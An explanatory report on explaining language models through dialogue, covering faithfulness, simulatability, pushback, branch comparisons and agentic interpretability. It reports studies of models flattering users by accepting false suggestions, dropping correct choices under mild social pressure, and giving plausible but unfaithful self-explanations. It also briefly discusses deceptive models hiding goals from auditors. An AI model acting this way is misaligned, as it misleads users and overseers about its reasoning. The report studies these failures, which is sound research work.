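# Interactive dialogue as a way of explaining language models

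## What it means to explain a language model in conversation

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text in reply to text. Because it works in ordinary language, people can ask it why it gave an answer, ask again if the reason is unclear, and object if the reason looks wrong. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, have also built chat systems for questioning other models, such as a model that scores loan applications. Explainable AI delivered through a chat with follow-up questions is called conversational XAI.

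Suppose a manager pastes two cover letters into a chatbot and asks which applicant is stronger. The model picks the second. When the manager asks why, it answers that the second applicant has more relevant experience. The manager checks the letters and objects that the first applicant has worked in the field longer. The model concedes the point but still picks the second applicant, this time because the second letter is more specific about results.

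The manager has learned that the first reason was wrong about the letters, but much less about how the model made its choice, because the conversation would read the same under several explanations. The specific results may have driven the choice all along, and the objection brought this out. The model may have produced the new reason only because the old one was no longer usable, in which case a second objection would have produced a third reason. Or the choice may have depended on something more mundane, such as which letter came last.

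### How a reply comes about

Training sets a model's weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them. The model uses them to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The text the model works from is its context. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* likens the context to a "working memory", separate from the training data.

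A chat is this procedure run repeatedly on a growing text. When the manager asks why, the input consists of both letters, the original question, the model's answer and the new question. When the manager objects, the input also includes the explanation. A developer guide from OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless", so the application or a service that keeps the history has to supply the earlier messages again. In one of the guide's examples, the user requests a joke and then asks why it is funny. The model can explain the joke because it is in the context for the second request.

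Many current models also write out some reasoning before they answer, often hidden from the user, and this text is not always kept for later turns. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* shows a conversation in which messages carry over from step to step but the reasoning is dropped, though some of the company's models can bring back reasoning from earlier turns. Anthropic's recent models keep it by default, but the system removes it for some older ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5. When the reasoning has been removed, a model asked "why?" has the letters and its own verdict, but no written record of how it got from one to the other. Very long chats can lose visible text too, since some interfaces drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary.

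The conversation doesn't change the model's weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes deployed models as largely static: whatever a model picks up from its context disappears when the session ends, and the layers that store what it learned in training stay fixed. So the manager's objection can change the next reply without correcting the model. A colleague who opens a new chat with the same two letters gets the model as it was before the objection.

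ChatGPT's memory feature may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones, according to OpenAI, but it adds this information as text in the context. OpenAI may also use chats to improve its models if the user's settings allow it, according to its *Your Year with ChatGPT*, but that training would happen later and would not affect the current conversation. Researchers are trying to let models update their weights after deployment. Behrouz and colleagues propose a "sleep" phase that moves knowledge from the context into the weights, and *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes experiments in which a model edits its own weights. In October 2026, though, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described models as largely static once deployed.

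### One-off explanations

Most research on explanation has dealt with one-off explanations, in which the system explains an output once and the user cannot follow up. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) illustrates several kinds of these explanations with one example. A model reads a product review and predicts whether the customer will buy the product. The review calls the product expensive but of high quality and very useful, and the model predicts a purchase.

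A feature-importance explanation scores the parts of the input by how much each contributed to the output. Here it would give high scores to "expensive", "high quality" and "very useful". A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if the review had called the product expensive and not very useful, the model would have predicted no purchase. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. Here the steps are that "expensive" is negative, that the other two phrases are positive, and that the positives outweigh the negative.

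A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an output. If asked afterwards, the model might reply that it predicted a purchase because the reviewer seemed to care more about quality than price. This category overlaps with the others, and Agarwal and colleagues count all three as self-explanations when the language model writes them. Self-explanations differ from tool-based explanations in where their content comes from. LIME, a widely used tool, runs a model on many altered versions of an input and estimates from the results which parts mattered. A chat system can then put LIME's scores into words. A language model can also list important words on request without any such measurement, and its list may look identical to one based on LIME's scores.

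One-off explanations often leave readers with unanswered questions. *InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a feature-importance method that ranks a punctuation mark as the most important token. Readers would want to ask what that means, but a static chart gives them no way to do so.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

The punctuation mark also shows that an explanation can be accurate but unconvincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output, from plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a person. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, reasoning that any explanation simplifies the model and so loses something.

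Conversely, an explanation can be convincing but leave out what affected the answer. Agarwal and colleagues reproduce an example about football, in which a model has to say whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. When option A is "implausible" and option B is "plausible", the model chooses B and explains that throw-ins are a common part of the game and that a player of Silva's skill could well take one. When the options are swapped, it chooses B again, which now means "implausible", and explains that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws and Silva is a midfielder. Someone who saw only one of these replies might well accept the reason given. Comparing them shows that the order of the options changed the model's judgment, which neither explanation mentions.

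The manager in the first example saw only one ordering of the letters. A reader who does not already know how the model works has nothing to check the explanation against, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of an explanation's quality measure plausibility and should play no part in judging faithfulness. The practical danger of a plausible explanation is overreliance, which means accepting a system's wrong output over one's own correct judgment.

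A third quality, simulatability, is how well a person who has seen an explanation can predict what the model will do on new inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and the explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. Someone who had read the first explanation about Silva would wrongly expect the same verdict after the options were swapped.

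*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) splits the counterfactual version into two requirements. An explanation should be general enough for the reader to infer something about the model's behavior on unseen inputs, and precise enough that those inferences match what the model does. An explanation can meet only one of these requirements. For example, "I preferred the letter that mentioned a 40% rise in sales" may be perfectly precise but barely help the manager predict which of the next two letters the model will prefer.

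Researchers do not quite agree on how simulatability relates to faithfulness. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes simulatability as shifting attention from faithfulness to usefulness, while *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports the view that it is a special case of faithfulness, in which a person or another language model does the predicting. A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting had no connection with how the model reached its outputs.

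### Three arrangements

Any conversational explanation involves an explained model, whose behaviour the user wants to understand, and an explainer, the system that talks to the user. The two may be the same model.

In the simplest arrangement, a language model explains itself. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, describe a user called David, who tells a travel assistant that he likes the outdoors and is travelling with a child. The assistant recommends a destination and, when he asks why, cites those two remarks. David cannot tell whether they shaped the recommendation or whether the model looked back through the chat for a reason that fitted. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, are doubtful about such accounts in general. They argue that the process that generates the answer also generates the explanation, and has no separate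 information about how the answer came about. This argument may not hold, because a model recomputes many of its internal states each time it reads the old text, and only testing can show whether its explanations draw on them. Most experiments on pushback and faithfulness concern models that explain themselves.

In other work, a chat system relays tool-based explanations of a different model, usually one that is not a language model. *Explainability Assistant* (2026) presents such a system for models that forecast energy consumption, and *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) sketches one for a model that predicts the risk of lung cancer. In the sketch, the user asks why the model rated a group of women over 65 as high risk. The system runs a feature-importance method and answers that the main reason was that they smoked, and that living in large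 cities also contributed. The user finds the second factor surprising, so the system runs a further analysis and reports that changing it can flip the prediction for 4 of the 15 people in the group. Much of the research with human participants uses this arrangement. Its findings should be applied with care to chatbots that explain themselves, because the user's surprise in this example led to a new calculation but could not change the risk model or its predictions.

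The remaining possibility, about which there is less evidence, is a chat system that relays tool-based explanations of a language model. Feldhus and colleagues' system, InterroLang, explains small language models that classify text, for example as hate speech. Its feature-importance scores come from a tool with access to the classifier's internals. Its written rationales come from another language model, which receives the text and the label and writes a justification, so they are neither measurements of the classifier nor self-explanations.

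*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) uses a single language model both to perform a task, such as fact checking, and to translate the user's questions into formal commands. When the user asks why the model made a given prediction, it translates the question into a command to fetch that case and "rationalize" it, then writes a self-explanation. Questions about which words were important go to a feature-importance tool instead. The user can get both kinds of explanation in the same chat.

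### What a user turn can do

A user can respond to an explanation in several ways. The examples below continue the conversation about the cover letters.

| What the turn does | Example | What might reasonably change in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for more | "Which results do you mean?" | The amount of detail |
| Asks for a different kind of explanation | "What would the first applicant have had to write to win?" | The form, here a counterfactual |
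| Disputes the explanation | "The first applicant has more experience, so that can't be why." | The reason, if it was mistaken |
| Disputes the answer | "I think the first applicant is stronger." | The answer, if the user has a point |
| Adds a fact | "The job is mostly writing." | The answer and the reason |
| Changes the task | "Now choose for a junior post." | Everything, since the question is new |

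A real message often does more than one of these. In the original objection, the manager disputed the explanation and also hinted that the answer might be wrong. Researchers use "pushback" for any turn that challenges the answer or the explanation, even without a reason, so a bare "Are you sure?" counts.

When a language model explains itself, each turn of the conversation becomes part of the input to the model the user is trying to understand. If the model changes its answer after the user objects, it may be correcting a mistake, or it may be showing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of whether the user is right. It is usually hard to tell which from a single conversation, because nobody sees what the model would have written if the user had replied differently.

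The researcher can get the missing replies from a branch comparison. This means returning to the point just before the objection and continuing the conversation from there, with the objection in some runs and a neutral "go on" in others. Each version needs several runs because replies vary by chance. If the model brings up the specific results as often after "go on" as after the objection, the objection probably didn't produce that reason.

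## Theoretical arguments: explanation as dialogue, and the user's reply as input

A branch comparison treats the user's reply as something that might distort an explanation. Most theorists of explanation as dialogue see the reply more favorably, because it shows the explainer what the other person has not understood. The two views are compatible if one distinguishes which causes an explainer chooses to mention from whether those causes were real.

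### Why explanation might need a conversation

Part of the case comes from research on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that two speakers share and take each other to share. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people add to it. In one example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", and she answers no only after he says "yeah". On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had not yet succeeded in asking his question when he finished saying it. A contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of understanding it. That evidence can be a nod, an "uh huh" or simply a fitting next turn. The two continue until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, a standard they call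 the grounding criterion.

Unlike a one-off explanation, which stops after the presentation phase, a chat leaves room for acceptance, though language models may not make much use of it. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites a comparison with human conversation in which dialogue written by language models was 77.5% less likely to contain grounding acts and often continued as if common ground already existed. The criterion also covers only understanding, not whether the explanation is true. The manager in the cover-letter example understood the false claim that the second applicant had more experience.

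The psychologist Denis Hilton treated causal explanation as a form of conversation. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research for people who build explainable AI, relies heavily on his division of explaining into two stages. The explainer first works out why something happened (diagnosis), then conveys this to someone else (presentation), with the aim of "closing a gap in his or her knowledge". Presentation follows the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation: say what you have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs, keep to the point and be clear. A good explainer therefore leaves out causes that the listener already knows. Someone who asks why the space shuttle Challenger exploded wants to hear about the faulty seals, not the oxygen in the atmosphere, which also played a part but is there at every launch.

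In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a fight at school, and then explained the assault to a partner. The researchers told some participants that the partner already knew about George, and others that the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants adapted their explanations to what the partner knew. An explanation can therefore depend on the listener even when the explainer's view of the causes does not change.

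But this works only if a diagnosis exists before the conversation starts. The participants had all read the report, but a language model that has just ranked two cover letters may have nothing comparable to present. It may produce the diagnosis only as it writes the explanation, with the listener's latest remark already in the context.

Miller also discusses work by Antaki and Leudar, who found that most statements in everyday explanations back up a claim. Their example is "The water is hot because the central heating is on." This is an explanation if the listener already knows that the water is hot, and an argument if the listener doubts it. The chatbot's remark about relevant experience can likewise be read as an argument for ranking the second applicant first or as a report of what produced the ranking. The manager's objection defeats the argument, but the report could still be true, because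 a mistaken reading of the letters could well have produced the ranking.

The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, also in Miller's review, proposed ending such a dialogue with an examination rather than accepting the listener's claim to understand. The listener has to answer new questions that go beyond what the explainer said. This is close to simulatability, and this report discusses such examinations below as a way to measure whether someone has learned from a conversation with a language model.

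### Explainers that react to the user

Computer scientists built explainers along these lines long before chatbots. *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) describes one for expert systems, which are programs that give advice by reasoning from knowledge that people have written down for them. Unlike other systems of the time, it could clarify an explanation that the user had misunderstood and take a follow-up question in context. It planned each explanation from a stock of strategies and recorded what it was trying to convey, which strategies it used, and what it assumed about the user. When the user responded, the system consulted this record to work out what had gone wrong.

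In *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report of a project at the University of Southern California, Paris gives a sample dialogue with an advisor that suggests improvements to programs written in the language Lisp. The component that explains the advice is part of the same software. The user wants code that is easier to maintain, and the advisor recommends replacing the command "setq" with "setf". The user asks why, and the advisor answers that the replacement makes code more maintainable. The user then asks "Why?" again, which is ambiguous. MYCIN, an older medical system, would have interpreted this as a question about the larger goal, why anyone would want maintainable code. The advisor interprets it as a question about its last statement, as most people would, and explains that "setf" works on a more general class of variables. The user asks for a definition of that class, gets one,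 and responds "Huh?" The advisor then looks up what the definition was for and which strategy it used, chooses a different strategy, and gives examples.

In *Pointing*, Moore and Swartout used the same record to support a simpler kind of input. Users pointed at the part of an explanation they wanted clarified, so the software didn't have to interpret a vaguely worded question. It still needed the record to identify the purpose of each part of its explanation.

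These explainers are a useful comparison because their explanations drew on a log of the software's reasoning. The software derived each recommendation from general principles and logged every step. By replying "Huh?", a user could change the wording, level of detail or examples in an explanation, but not the log. If the user had suggested that "setf" was better because it runs faster, the system would have found no such step. This matches Hilton's scheme, with the diagnosis stored separately and the presentation adjusted to the listener. A language model responds to "Huh?" far more flexibly than Moore and Swartout's system did, but it has no log of this kind.

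Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, worry that a simplified explanation of a complex model may hide something important. They propose making explanations interactive, so that users can "drill down until they are satisfied". Users could ask why the model did not give some other output, request more detail or the training examples that mattered most, ask what small change would flip the output, change the input themselves, or try to correct the model.

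Weld and Bansal illustrate this with an imagined exchange about an image classifier that tells dogs from fish. A separate interface explains the classifier by running analysis tools on it. The classifier correctly labels a picture as a fish. The user asks for an explanation, gets one from LIME, and worries that the classifier is relying more on the background than on the fish. The user then asks for the most influential training images. They contain sea anemones, but the classifier also seems to recognize the clownfish. Finally, the user edits the background out of the picture and submits it again.

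In that last step, the user stops collecting explanations of the classifier and tests it. The label it gives the edited picture does not depend on the conversation so far. An unfaithful explanation can still be plausible, so the user's satisfaction is a weak reason to stop asking questions.

### Agentic interpretability

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes the fullest argument for using conversation to understand language models. It is a position paper with hypothetical examples and no experiments. In most of the examples, the language model being explained is also the explainer. A method counts as agentic interpretability if it "proactively assists human understanding" over several turns by developing and using a mental model of the user, which helps the user develop a better mental model of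 the language model. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" interpretability, which analyzes a model's internals without its cooperation.

The definition has three components. The first is proactive assistance, in which the model may clarify something unprompted or suggest what to explore next. The second is interaction over multiple turns, so that understanding can build gradually. The third is a mutual mental model. A mental model here is an internal representation that someone uses to reason about a thing, and it need not be complete or consist of rules. The language model's version may be no more than the conversation itself, including, for example, the user's remark that they know nothing about gravitational waves. It could also be explicit, such as an organized graph of what the user has understood and where they are confused. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language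 Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) uses terms from educational research for the corresponding skills. Monitoring means asking questions to find gaps in the learner's knowledge, and scaffolding means adjusting the amount of help accordingly.

Kim and colleagues justify the two halves of the third component separately. Without information about the user, a model would have to guess which single explanation might work, which is feasible for simple concepts but wasteful for hard ones. The user's mental model of the machine matters because Kim and colleagues value human understanding partly for its own sake, whereas most interpretability research treats explanations as a means to something else, such as debugging or trust. They value it this way because without it people may fall further and further behind the systems they use. One of their examples builds on earlier research in which grandmasters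 learned new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero. A version that could talk might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and then set puzzles to match.

Interactive dialogue is hard to evaluate because it is what Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". The user's replies are part of the method that produces the interpretation, whereas a person "in the loop" usually supervises a system or supplies it with judgments. Researchers therefore cannot evaluate the method without the user. Users differ in what they know and how they like to learn, and a small change in wording can change what the model writes next. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes it very hard to reproduce results, run controlled comparisons or isolate one variable's effect. They suggest having language models play the user during development for quick, cheap feedback,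 though the final test still requires real people.

#### Two goals and how to measure them

Kim and colleagues distinguish two things a user might want and define notation for both. Let x be an input to the model and y an output. A concept function f returns a value, c = f(x, y), for whatever property the user cares about. A person may define the property, such as whether y is a correct answer to x. The property may also depend on the model, such as whether the model would judge y to be a good response.

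In the case Kim and colleagues call "improve", the user wants the model to do better by a human standard. The conversation might reveal that the model M has a poor grasp of a code base and would benefit from having the documentation in its instructions. The user adds the documentation, producing a modified model M′. The test is whether f(x, M′(x)) is better on average than f(x, M(x)), with some limit on how much else may change, since otherwise the user could just swap in a stronger model. One could object that this measures how much the model improves, not how well anybody understands it. Kim and colleagues call that objection reasonable and agree that other methods might improve the model as much or more. They reply that proactive help from the model can be added to any of those methods, and that being able to change a system as intended is concrete evidence of understanding it.

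In the other case, "learn", the user wants to learn one of the model's concepts. Suppose the model tells the user that it prefers responses in flowery language. The user then sees new inputs and outputs and predicts how the model will judge them. The measure of success is how often the prediction ĉ matches the true value c. If nobody can look up the true value, as with some superhuman chess concepts, the measure has to be a practical result, such as whether the player's rating goes up.

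This is simulatability with a conversation in place of the explanation, and it has the same weaknesses. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found that self-explanations did help people predict a model's answers, but that the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the new inputs. A conversation also adds a new problem. If the researcher obtains the model's judgments in the same chat in which the model said it liked flowery language, that statement is in the context and may influence the judgments. The user's predictions could then come true because of the conversation, even if the model had no such preference beforehand. The judgments used to check the predictions therefore need to come from fresh conversations.

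#### Objections and replies

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may miss important behavior in a model that misleads the user, so they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work such as auditing a model for hidden goals. They also think that current models are mostly cooperative, which makes this a good time to develop the conversational approach. They suggest combining the two in "open-model surgery", in which researchers talk to a model while altering its internal workings, much as neurosurgeons talk to a patient who is awake during an operation. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers can see for themselves. That seems a reasonable hope, but the evidence against a false statement would come from the interventions rather than the conversation.

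Another objection is that a conversation leaves nothing for other people to examine. A heat map or a list of influential training examples looks the same to everyone, so people can criticize it and perhaps reach agreement. Kim and colleagues reply that the model can end the conversation by writing a summary, like meeting notes, which the participants can check and revise. This does produce a document, but it depends on the conversation. Two users whose conversations went differently may get different summaries of the same behavior, each accurate about what was said.

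They also raise a more fundamental difficulty than either objection, which is that models "do not know why they behave as they do". They compare models to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to teach the rules they follow. As a remedy, they propose that the person and the model find out together, with the person posing hypothetical cases and asking what the model would do.

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) discuss the proposal in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, a review of how to interpret systems in which language models plan, use tools and work together. They warn that fluent rationales may be unfaithful. They also object that the user's questions become part of the explanatory procedure, so the resulting interpretation depends on the path the conversation took. Kim and colleagues had already admitted the practical consequences, such as poor reproducibility. The more serious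 worry is that, if the path decides the interpretation, two users can come away with incompatible accounts of the same output, and neither can tell from the conversation which is right.

However, it is not always a fault for an explanation to depend on the path the dialogue takes. The people who explained George's assault gave different explanations to different partners, and Moore and Swartout's system was designed to do so. Whether the dependence is a fault is determined by what the user's reply can affect.

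### What the reply can and cannot cause

Let x now be everything in the context when the model first answers, and y its answer. The expression p(y | x) stands for the probability of the answer y given the context x. The user asks why, and the model writes an explanation e₁. The user replies with u₁, and the model explains again. Each piece of text comes from the same model with a longer context:

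| Text | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| First answer | p(y \| x) |
| First explanation | p(e \| x, y) |
| Second explanation | p(e \| x, y, e₁, u₁) |
| New answer, if the model gives one | p(y \| x, y, e₁, u₁) |

The user wrote the reply u₁ after the model had produced its first answer y, so the reply cannot have caused that answer, but it helps shape the second explanation. If the model answers again, the reply is in the context for the new answer and is a legitimate cause of it.

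Whatever caused the model's first answer was settled before the user replied, so when the second explanation is about that answer, whether it affirms or denies a given cause should not depend on what the user suggested. The reply may still affect which causes the model mentions and in how much detail, as it would with any good explainer. A question can also bring out a true cause that the first explanation left out.

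Suppose a language model moderates comments for a local newspaper and flags "Well done, idiots. You closed the library AGAIN." as toxic. A human moderator asks why, and the model answers that the tone is hostile. The moderator then asks whether the capital letters were the reason. The model replies that they were, because they read as shouting.

The changed explanation may be a better account of the old answer, if the capitals did contribute and the first explanation was too vague to include them. Or the model may have in effect judged the comment again once the user pointed out the capitals, and be giving the reason for this new judgment as if it were the reason for the first. Or the model may simply be agreeing with the user, in which case it would have accepted almost any suggestion. A model that accepts every suggestion is right whenever the user is right, so a user who suggests the correct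 cause and gets a "yes" has learned very little.

A user can sometimes tell without any experiment that the model is explaining a new answer instead of its first one. If an explanation of the first answer relies on something the user mentioned only later, it is wrong. For example, the moderator might have mentioned that the commenter had been harassing council staff for weeks, and the model might have replied that it flagged the comment as part of a pattern of harassment. That could be a sound reason to flag the comment now, but it cannot be why the model flagged it before, because the information was not yet in the context.

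Other cases are harder, partly because the model usually has no record of its reasons. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) classifies an explanation that the user requests in a separate turn as a report after the fact, not the reasoning that led to the answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) concludes that such reports are better read as plausible text than as a readout of the process. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) suggests how much a written record can matter. The researchers had fifteen models choose between two responses and then told them, in a friendly tone, that they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost never accepted this. But some models' resistance depended on the reasoning they had written alongside their choice. When the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 give only a label in the first turn, its acceptance of the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models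 that corrected the friendly false claim still tended to abandon their choice under mild social pressure.

Those false claims were about which response the model had chosen, and that choice was still visible in the chat. The causes of a choice usually are not visible there, so models might be even easier to mislead about them, though the experiment did not test this.

### What the user may be correcting

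The user's side of the exchange can be unclear too. In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) list the kinds of input people give to AI systems, mostly considering cases where a separate tool explains a classifier or a set of rules. People can give input about the outputs by supplying examples, labelling them, giving a thumbs up, or revealing their preferences through what they click on. They can also give input about the reasoning by rejecting or editing a rule, accepting or rating an explanation, marking the parts of the model's input that the explanation should not have relied on, or explaining a judgment of their own.

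One response on the list is to agree with the output but reject the reason given for it. In a chat, "that's not the right reason" can mean that the explanation misdescribes what the model did, or that the explanation is accurate but the model relied on something it should have ignored. Dix and colleagues can mostly set the first meaning aside, because they presume that the explanation tool matches the model's behavior. The user is then rejecting either the model's reasoning or an explanation that is hard to follow. A model's explanation of itself may not match its behavior, so the moderator who objects to the capital letters may be disputing a fact about the model or a policy about comments. A compliant reply such as "You're right, capitals shouldn't matter" addresses the policy but appears to address the factual question.

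Users can also give explanations. Dix and colleagues describe skeptical learning, in which the system challenges a person whose label seems to contradict an earlier one. If the system asks why two very similar cases got different labels, the person might answer that some property is much larger in one of them. The system can then learn from that distinction. The explanation describes the person's judgment, and it becomes true of the system only after the system has learned from it.

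Dix and colleagues describe two ways a system can learn from its users. In a short-term loop, the user's critique improves the immediate response, and in a long-term loop, validated explanations become training data. On its own, a chat with a language model provides only the short-term loop. TeachMe, a question-answering system, adds something like the long-term one by keeping users' corrections for later questions. Dix and colleagues also ask whether feedback applies only to the case at hand or in general, and whether it comes from an expert or a novice. An expert may be able to judge whether an explanation is accurate, whereas a novice can mostly report whether it was clear and helpful. Users seldom state the scope of their feedback or their expertise in a chat, so the model has to infer both.

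### A branch comparison with numbers

The comment about the library can show how a branch comparison separates these possibilities. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The researcher first tests what affected the label, without asking the model for reasons. In fresh conversations, the model labels the original comment toxic in 97 of 100 runs. It does so in 9 of 100 runs when the researcher deletes "idiots", and in 96 of 100 when the researcher deletes "AGAIN" instead. So the insult had a large effect on the label, and the word in capitals had almost no effect.

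The researcher then returns to the original conversation, just after the model's vague first explanation about a hostile tone, and continues it 100 times with each of three replies. One reply is neutral, one suggests the true cause and one suggests the false cause. For each run, the researcher records which causes the model affirms for its first label and whether it withdraws that label.

| User's reply | Affirms the insult | Affirms the capitals | Withdraws the label |
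|---|---|---|---|
| "Please explain again." | 60 | 10 | 2 |
| "Wasn't it the word 'idiots'?" | 95 | 8 | 1 |
| "Wasn't it the capital letters?" | 55 | 70 | 15 |

Much of the apparent improvement in the second row could be the model agreeing with the user. A hint from the user raises the share of explanations that name the real cause from 60% to 95%, but in the third row a false hint raises the share that name a false cause from 10% to 70%. If the model had affirmed the capitals in about 10 runs whatever the user suggested, the case that dialogue gives a better account of the old answer would be much stronger.

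The 15 withdrawals need separate treatment. In those runs, the model might reason that capital letters are not an insult and that the comment should stand. The user's reply caused this new decision, even if it was a poor reason for it, so an explanation that cites the reply may be accurate about that decision. It should not be counted as an explanation of the first label, which was a different answer.

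Even a model that accepted only true suggestions might not be reporting on its own processing. Anyone who read the comment would guess that "idiots" mattered more than "AGAIN", without knowing anything about the model. To address this, researchers can choose cases with an unlikely cause, such as the order of the options in the football example. They can also give the same conversation to a different language model and ask it to explain the first model's label. If the second model explains the label equally well, the first model's explanations don't show that it has special knowledge of itself.

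With 100 runs, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the drop from 60 to 55 in the table could easily be chance, unlike the rise from 10 to 70. Research on models' written reasoning also uses repeated sampling. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that a single sample is inadequate for claims about causes and regenerates the text that follows a fixed point in a model's reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports results from 100 continuations at each sentence. Both vary the model's own reasoning, whereas a branch comparison varies what the user writes.

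The researcher, not a real user, also has to choose the replies. In ordinary chats, people write u₁ after reading e₁, and they presumably object more often to bad explanations, which have the most room to improve. Comparing ordinary chats with and without objections would therefore mix the effect of the objection with the quality of the first explanation.

The deletion test can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same result. Miller's review describes a beetle with two genetic mutations, either of which is enough to lengthen its wings, so removing only one changes nothing. Similarly, a comment with two insults might stay toxic when either one is deleted, and the researcher would have to delete each alone and then both together. Deleting a word can also change the tone or grammar of the rest, so it helps to try a neutral substitute as well.

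It also matters that the shortened comment goes into a fresh conversation. In the old one, the original comment, the label and the explanation are still in the context, and the model may repeat its verdict to stay consistent. The same applies to the hypothetical cases that Kim and colleagues want users to pose. If the moderator asks in the chat whether the comment would have passed without the word "idiots", the model's answer is a prediction about itself, which is another explanation to check. The moderator can check it by pasting the shortened comment into a new chat, where the model has to label it.

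## Interviews and design studies: what people want from an explaining system

In interviews, people mostly want to question a model as they would a colleague. They don't ask to check an explanation by pasting a comment into a new chat, although that is a good way to do it. The largest group of interviews is about classifiers and risk models explained by separate tools. Newer studies look at people using chatbots.

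### Complaints about one-off explanations

Lakkaraju and colleagues based their sketch of a chat about lung cancer risk on half-hour interviews with 26 people who regularly used explanation tools. These were feature-importance tools such as LIME and SHAP. Fourteen of the people were doctors who also did research and worked with models that diagnose illnesses ranging from diabetes to rare cancers. The other 12 were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. Eleven of the 26 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and nobody understood the workings of any other method.

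They did find the tools useful. All 26 liked getting some understanding of deep learning models, and 21 liked seeing which features counted for or against a prediction. But 25 disliked being unable to have a conversation about the explanation, and 23 disliked being unable to ask questions of their own. Twenty-four also complained that they could not tell how accurate an explanation was. One described constantly worrying about relying on an incorrect explanation or ignoring a correct one.

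When the interviewers asked what else explanations should offer, 24 of the 26 participants brought up interactive dialogue themselves. The interviewers suggested it to the other two, and in the end 25 participants were in favor. They agreed less on the details. 23 wanted the system to remember the conversation, 21 wanted it to respond in real time, and 17 wanted it to decide which explanation method to run.

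Lakkaraju and colleagues drew five principles from the interviews. An interactive system should:

1. understand a continuing series of requests and match each to a suitable explanation
2. give informative answers that fit the situation
3. provide a reliable indication of how far to trust each explanation
4. spare users from writing code
5. interpret each message in light of the earlier conversation.

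A current chatbot satisfies the fourth principle easily and the fifth fairly well. The third is much harder to satisfy, because LIME can produce different scores when run twice on the same prediction, and there are few measures of an explanation's quality. A language model that explains itself can state its confidence in the explanation, but that statement is also a self-explanation and needs to be checked.

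### The XAI Question Bank

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled the XAI Question Bank, a list of questions people might want to ask about an AI. They first surveyed explanation methods for machine learning models and wrote down questions that each method could answer. Then they interviewed 20 design and user-experience practitioners at IBM, whose products included tools for doctors and supply chain managers. The practitioners listed questions that their users asked about the AI, then went through cards showing the questions in the bank.

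The interviews yielded 170 user questions, and the bank's categories already covered 124 of them. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 others as too specific to one product. The remaining 24 led to additions, such as questions about how a system changes over time.

Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2022), in *From Black Boxes to Conversations*, built a chat agent around the question bank. The agent is separate from the model it explains. It runs explanation tools and puts the results into prepared sentences. In their sample conversation, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The person is 39 and works 20 hours a week for a state government, and the model predicts an income of $50,000 or less. The table applies five of the bank's question types to this case.

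| Type | Example | What an answer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Why | "Why does the model predict a low income for this person?" | The features that contributed most |
| Why not | "Why low and not high?" | What stands between this person and the other prediction |
| What if | "What would it predict if they worked 40 hours a week?" | The prediction for the altered input |
| How to be that | "What would have to change to get a high prediction?" | A small change that flips the prediction |
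| How to still be this | "How much could change without affecting the prediction?" | The range in which the prediction holds |

The agent answers the "why not" question by saying that the prediction would flip if the person were at least 66.3 years old and ran an incorporated business. The user objects that this is hard and asks for an answer that changes only the occupation. The agent searches again and suggests a job in tech support. The first answer may have been accurate about the model, but it didn't help the user, who had to add a condition the agent could not have guessed.

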